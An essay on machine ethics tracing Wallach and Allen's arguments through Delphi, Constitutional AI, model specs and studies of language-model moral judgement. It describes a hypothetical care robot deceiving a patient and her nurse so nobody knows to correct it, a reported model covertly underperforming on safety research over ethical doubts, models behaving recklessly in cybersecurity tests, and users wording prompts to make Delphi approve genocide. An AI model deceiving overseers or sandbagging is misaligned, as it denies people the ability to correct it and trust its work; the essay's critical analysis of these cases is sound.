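A machine that acts on its own moral judgement may also be harder to correct when that judgement is wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raised a related worry about human freedom. They described a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. The right decision depends on details that are hard to program. Formosa and Ryan answered that an ordinary breathalyser does not account for those details, so a machine that could weigh the danger to her might well do better.

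Moor thought robots short of full moral agency would be easy to correct because they would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram them when they went wrong. This would entitle people to correct a robot, but they would also have to notice its mistake, and the robot would have to let them fix it. Formosa and Ryan mention that developers might build a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Such a robot might also deceive her nurse for the patient's own good, and then nobody would know that it needed correcting.

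Blind obedience is dangerous too. In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him return to crime. A blindly obedient care robot would also give a confused patient a second dose of medication if she asked for it.

A designer can guard against both dangers, because refusing an order is different from resisting correction. The care robot can withhold the second dose, explain why, and still let the nurse switch it off. Poulsen proposed a similar approach, which he called limited moral freedom. Machines would make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations, and those decisions could never override safety measures. But this excludes unforeseen situations, which were Wallach's reason for wanting moral machines.

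### Stopping the machines instead

The remaining alternative is not to deploy the machines. In the eight-author joint paper, Winfield denied that explicit moral agents were inevitable and noted that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed in 2019. Erica Neely found it implausible that people would stop partway through developing more capable machines. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson held that autonomous machines were already on their way, which made a need for machine ethics inevitable. Formosa and Ryan argued that an outcome should not be favoured just because it is inevitable.

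Wallach later focused more on which machines people should build. In *A Dangerous Master* (2015, reissued 2024), he argued that there are "inflection points" when societies can still change a technology's course. He and the law professor Gary Marchant proposed governance coordinating committees, small bodies that would monitor a field such as AI and bring together its regulators, companies and researchers.

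Wallach took his strongest position on weapons. Moral Machines (2012), a post on his and Allen's blog, includes the question of whether talk of artificial moral agents lowers the barriers to warfare. Around that time, Wallach proposed that the US president sign an order declaring that autonomous weapons violate the laws of war. He argued that machines lacked the judgement to tell fighters from civilians or to weigh civilian deaths against a military aim. He also argued that delegating such decisions was wrong because nobody can hold a machine responsible for killing. In 2017 he published a ten-point plan in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, for working towards a ban on at least some of these weapons.

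Wallach thought that moral faculties would not be enough for autonomous weapons, which is consistent with his claim that autonomous systems elsewhere would need them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted to program military robots with the laws of war, and argued that such robots could avoid the crimes that human soldiers commit. Better software of this kind might one day resolve Wallach's objection about judgement, but it could not resolve his objection about responsibility, because functional morality does not make a machine responsible for anything.

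His position on weapons therefore leaves most of the original argument intact. In 2009 he had already named weapons among the machines people might have to stop, and he later called for a ban on them. In doing so he gave up, at least for weapons, the assumption that society will not stop them, although he could have campaigned for a ban while expecting to lose. But if governments can make that assumption false by passing a law, artificial moral agents are necessary only as long as governments choose not to pass one.

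## Can ethics be built into machines, and has it been?

Most of *Moral Machines* is about how engineers could turn ethics into something a computer can use. Wallach and Allen divided the possible methods into top-down and bottom-up approaches. They expected each to fail by itself and favoured a hybrid of the two.

### Rules, examples or both

In a top-down approach, programmers write an explicit moral theory or set of rules into the machine. In a talk on the book, Wallach (2010) gave the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as examples. The approach is attractive because people can read the rules beforehand and check the machine's choices against them.

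One difficulty is that rules conflict. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. A surgical robot has to break the first half of that law to obey the second. Its programmers could add an exception for surgery, but then they would have to define surgery, and the next awkward case would need another exception.

Utilitarianism avoids this problem because it has only one rule, which is to choose the action that produces the most welfare overall. But applying that rule requires a lot of calculation. For each available action, the machine must work out who would be better or worse off, by how much, and how likely each outcome is. Those effects have further effects, with no natural stopping point. A machine with ten options at each step would have to compare ten billion plans to look ten steps ahead. Any real machine must therefore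 ignore some consequences, and choosing which ones to ignore is itself a moral decision.

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples or experience, roughly as a child does, or programmers try to reproduce the evolution of a moral sense. Neither method requires anyone to define goodness first. But the machine may learn an accidental feature of its examples, or the prejudices of the people who supplied them, and without an explicit standard it cannot detect such errors.

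Allen had argued for combining the approaches since 2000. In a Carnegie Council podcast of May 2022, he described a hybrid as a system with the quick, learned responses of the bottom-up approach and a top-down capacity to reflect on them. Wallach's 2006 lecture came closest to a design in its discussion of LIDA, a model of the mind by computer scientist Stan Franklin. LIDA works in cycles of about a fifth of a second. Wallach suggested that something like emotional reactions could influence one stage of the cycle and rules could enter at another. Franklin had built a small version for the US Navy, but nobody had tested whether the full model could make moral decisions.

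### Faculties beyond reasoning

Wallach and Allen doubted that reasoning would be enough, even in a hybrid. In the same lecture, Wallach (2007) suggested that human reasoning may rest on emotion. People constantly like and dislike things, and these reactions narrow what they consider before they start to deliberate. If that is right, emotion helps people work out what to ignore, which is the problem a utilitarian computer cannot solve.

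Wallach thought many early systems would not need emotions, and others would only have to recognise them in people. A robot caring for an old person at home should notice when she looks confused. It would also need sociability, the ability to read social cues and give cues that people understand. Finally, it would need a theory of mind, the ability to recognise that people have their own beliefs and intentions.

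Wallach argued that some kinds of moral reasoning also require a body that moves through the world, so a computer without one would be unable to make certain decisions. He thought this limit might not matter for driverless trains or investment programs, but would matter for many systems that deal directly with people.

Consciousness was the hardest case. Engineers were trying to build it by splitting it into functions such as planning and imagination, then splitting those into smaller tasks. Wallach pointed out that putting the pieces back together was the hard part, and that engineers wouldn't learn whether the original theory was right until they had done so.

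### Guarini's 22 cases

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried the bottom-up approach on a very small scale with a neural network, a program that adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs match the answers in its training examples. According to Wallach, Guarini gave it 22 short cases of killing, each with a verdict. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, but not in one where he makes a lot of money.

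Guarini then tested the network on 38 more cases, and it classified them fairly well. But unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things, the network could become biased against men or women. It was responding only to a name that happened to go with one verdict, since it had no concept of sex. The network also could not state a principle or give a reason for any of its verdicts, and Guarini thought more developed moral agents would have to do so.

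Dancy, the philosopher who challenged Allen in 2011, would not have objected to the lack of a principle, since he doubted that morality consists of principles. The lack of reasons is a bigger problem, because without them people cannot easily tell whether a network's verdict depended on the lives saved or on the name Jack. Wallach said it was an open question whether larger sets of examples would remove the biases.

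### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed in. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and several universities, used about 77,000 times as many examples as Guarini. Wallach called Delphi the first serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgements, though in the 2022 podcast he mistakenly credited it to OpenAI.

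The team started with a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. They used a version with extra training in common-sense questions, because a moral verdict often depends on facts such as what happens when a child touches a live wire. They then trained it on 1.7 million judgements that paid online workers had made about everyday situations. The system could respond to small changes in wording. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong.

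Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, reported that Delphi matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of new examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched 79.5% without extra training. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on judgements from the same collection as the test examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt. Delphi still reached 86.9% with a thousandth of the training data, which suggests that the original language model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

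The score also measures agreement, so if most of the workers shared a prejudice, Delphi would score higher by repeating it. The workers were mainly educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues chose a bottom-up method partly to keep their own values out of the system, but they conceded that they could not do this completely. They still had to decide, for example, whose judgements to collect.

The public found worse problems within days of the release. Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but users could get it to approve of genocide by adding that it would save enough people. In a critique for Carnegie Council, Allen and the philosopher Brett Karlan noted that Delphi found it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Allen also got Delphi to condemn putting a system like Delphi on the internet. Some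 of its verdicts were racist and sexist. The team added a disclaimer and then a page of conditions that users had to accept.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) also objects that many of Delphi's judgements were not moral ones. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues replied that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. That may be a fair reply about etiquette, but advice about an allergy is neither a moral rule nor a social convention. A machine that treats moral rules, conventions and medical advice as the same kind of "bad" has no basis for deciding which should give way when they conflict.

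Allen mainly criticised the team for dismissing top-down methods as a failure and going straight to bottom-up ones without considering a hybrid. He and Karlan also complained that the original paper used both terms without mentioning the two decades of work they came from. The 2025 version largely accepts the point. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find moral principles by studying many people's judgements, and later decided that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles also used to correct the judgements. Jiang and colleagues concluded that machines would benefit from both approaches, and included two experiments with hybrids.

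Delphi only predicted what people would say about a sentence, so it was not an artificial moral agent. Other researchers came a little closer to building one by using Delphi to steer programs that chose actions in text-based games.

### Written principles for language models

Language model developers now combine the two approaches in a way that neither Guarini nor the Delphi team did. They first train a model to predict human text, including novels, arguments and advice columns, from which it learns a great deal about how people judge one another. They then train it on feedback, in which people or other AI models mark some answers as better than others. Both steps are bottom-up. Many developers also write a document describing how the model should behave and use it in training, which is the top-down part.

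Anthropic published one method for building ethics into a machine, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then chooses between pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace some of the feedback that people would otherwise give.

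Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is much longer and relies less on rules. The company argues in it that good judgement can adapt to new situations, which rules often fail to anticipate. This is close to Wallach's reason for wanting functional morality. A few prohibitions remain absolute, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and the constitution's main author, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that it is meant to explain to Claude its position in the world and what matters. She also said that models must be very responsive to human oversight for now.

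OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI gave much the same reason as Anthropic for relying more on values, namely that capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

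This approach has the ingredients of the hybrid that Wallach and Allen proposed, since the models learn from examples and their developers try to correct the results with explicit principles. Unlike Guarini's network, the models can also give reasons. A model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can compare a first reaction with a principle, which looks a lot like the reflective capacity Allen asked for.

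However, the principles affect the model mostly by changing its training examples and feedback, not by checking each decision as a separate set of rules. The model therefore learns them in the same statistical way as everything else. It may generalise a principle wrongly, just as Guarini's network generalised wrongly from the Jack and Jill cases. Its developers also cannot be sure that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer. Wallach and Allen's worry about bottom-up learning therefore applies to the top-down part as well.

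The models have also acquired some faculties beyond reasoning. They are good at recognising emotions and intentions in text, an ability Wallach thought a care robot would need. But most have no body, and nobody knows whether they feel anything.

### Alignment without moral judgement

The developers of these models usually call their work alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. Wallach distinguished alignment from machine ethics in the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). Machine ethicists started with simple machines and asked how to give them some moral sensitivity as they became more capable. Alignment researchers started with the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people and asked how to keep their values in line with human values.

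For years, machine ethicists and value alignment researchers hardly knew each other. Wallach first heard the term "value alignment" at a conference in Puerto Rico, where he and Moor were the only people who had been active in machine ethics. Most of the alignment researchers there seemed not to know the field existed. He later ran three annual workshops with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman to bring the two groups together. By 2019 he thought the fields were converging, because the alignment researchers' first experiments dealt with simple systems and were, in effect, experiments in machine ethics.

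The aims can still differ, because an aligned system may follow its developer's intentions without making any moral judgement of its own. If a nurse tells a care robot never to give a second dose, the robot can obey without any information about why a second dose would be bad. Its behaviour is then only as good as the nurse's instructions, and nobody will have given it instructions for the unforeseen situations Wallach described.

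THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the company's draft code for its models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A model could follow such a code by recognising what a rule required and stopping, without any view on whether the rule was fair.

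This is close to the previous section's suggestion that machines should stop and ask whenever a moral question arises. It works well when stopping is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI also give human oversight a high priority, but they expect their models to use more judgement within it. This may make their models better at handling situations that no rule covers, but also harder to predict.

### Good answers and good conduct

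Researchers have mostly tested the moral judgement of language models by asking them questions. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who compared the model's advice with Appiah's rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But the ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and fluent writing can make poor advice seem wise.

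*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a weakness that such ratings would miss. The researchers put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also favoured inaction more strongly. In a second study, most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might therefore advise both against reporting a colleague and against keeping quiet about him. The researchers traced these biases to the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If they are right, training meant to improve the models' behaviour also introduced a new fault. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may not share these biases.

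Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu tested versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek on "tragic" trade-offs, in which both options have a serious moral cost. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, the models reported that these choices were difficult. Yet all four chose the same option in nearly 87% of the trials, usually the one that put workers' safety ahead of the environment or job training, whereas people in earlier research had split about evenly. The researchers called the models' reported difficulty "crocodile tears" and inferred that the models had a hidden ranking of values.

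That inference goes a little too far. A judge can find a case hard and still decide it the same way every time, and an even split among people may only mean that different people hold different firm opinions. The uniformity is instead a concern because, if millions of people ask for advice and the leading models all resolve a dilemma the same way, one contestable ranking of values could spread widely without anyone having argued for it.

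All three studies also make it clear to the model that it faces a moral question. In ordinary work, a model has to notice the question unprompted and act on its answer, which the Claude models failed to do in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. A high score on dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well.

Moral considerations may also affect a machine's behavior in ways that nobody wants. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. If the doubts caused the drop, the model was sensitive to moral considerations in roughly the way Wallach wanted, but it was not aligned. A person with the same doubts could have objected openly, and the researchers could have answered the objection or changed the task.

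### Wallach's verdict

Wallach does not seem to think anyone has built a moral machine. Human Layer AI's notes to the podcast episode *AI Has No Conscience. Here's Why That's Dangerous* summarise his answer to whether AI can be moral as "Probably Not" and describe emotions as non-negotiable in ethical decisions. The wording is the host's, but it fits what Wallach said about emotion in 2006. The notes also mention the flawed internet text that models learn from and the claim that corporate self-governance has never worked. The summary of *A Dangerous Master Revisited*, his March 2026 interview for UN Library & Archives Geneva, mentions an urgent need for oversight to align technology with human and environmental interests.

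The best support for Wallach's view of emotion comes from studies of psychopaths, who feel little empathy or guilt but can give much the same answers to moral dilemmas as anyone else. They know the right answer, but it has little influence on what they do. A language model that scores well on moral dilemmas and then behaves recklessly in a task looks uncomfortably similar.

However, Wallach and Allen defined a moral agent by how it regulates its behaviour. By that standard, a current model that declines to help with a poisoning because someone would die is a limited and unreliable artificial moral agent, whether or not it feels anything. Wallach can fairly reply that this falls far short of full moral agency, but he did not claim in 2007 that autonomous systems would need full moral agency.

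People still disagree about whether training can do what empathy and guilt do in humans, and make a machine give enough weight to possible harm to others while working on another task. OpenAI's finding suggests that ethical considerations can change a model's behaviour even if no one has shown that it has feelings, but the break-ins during testing suggest that developers cannot yet rely on those considerations to do so at the right moment.
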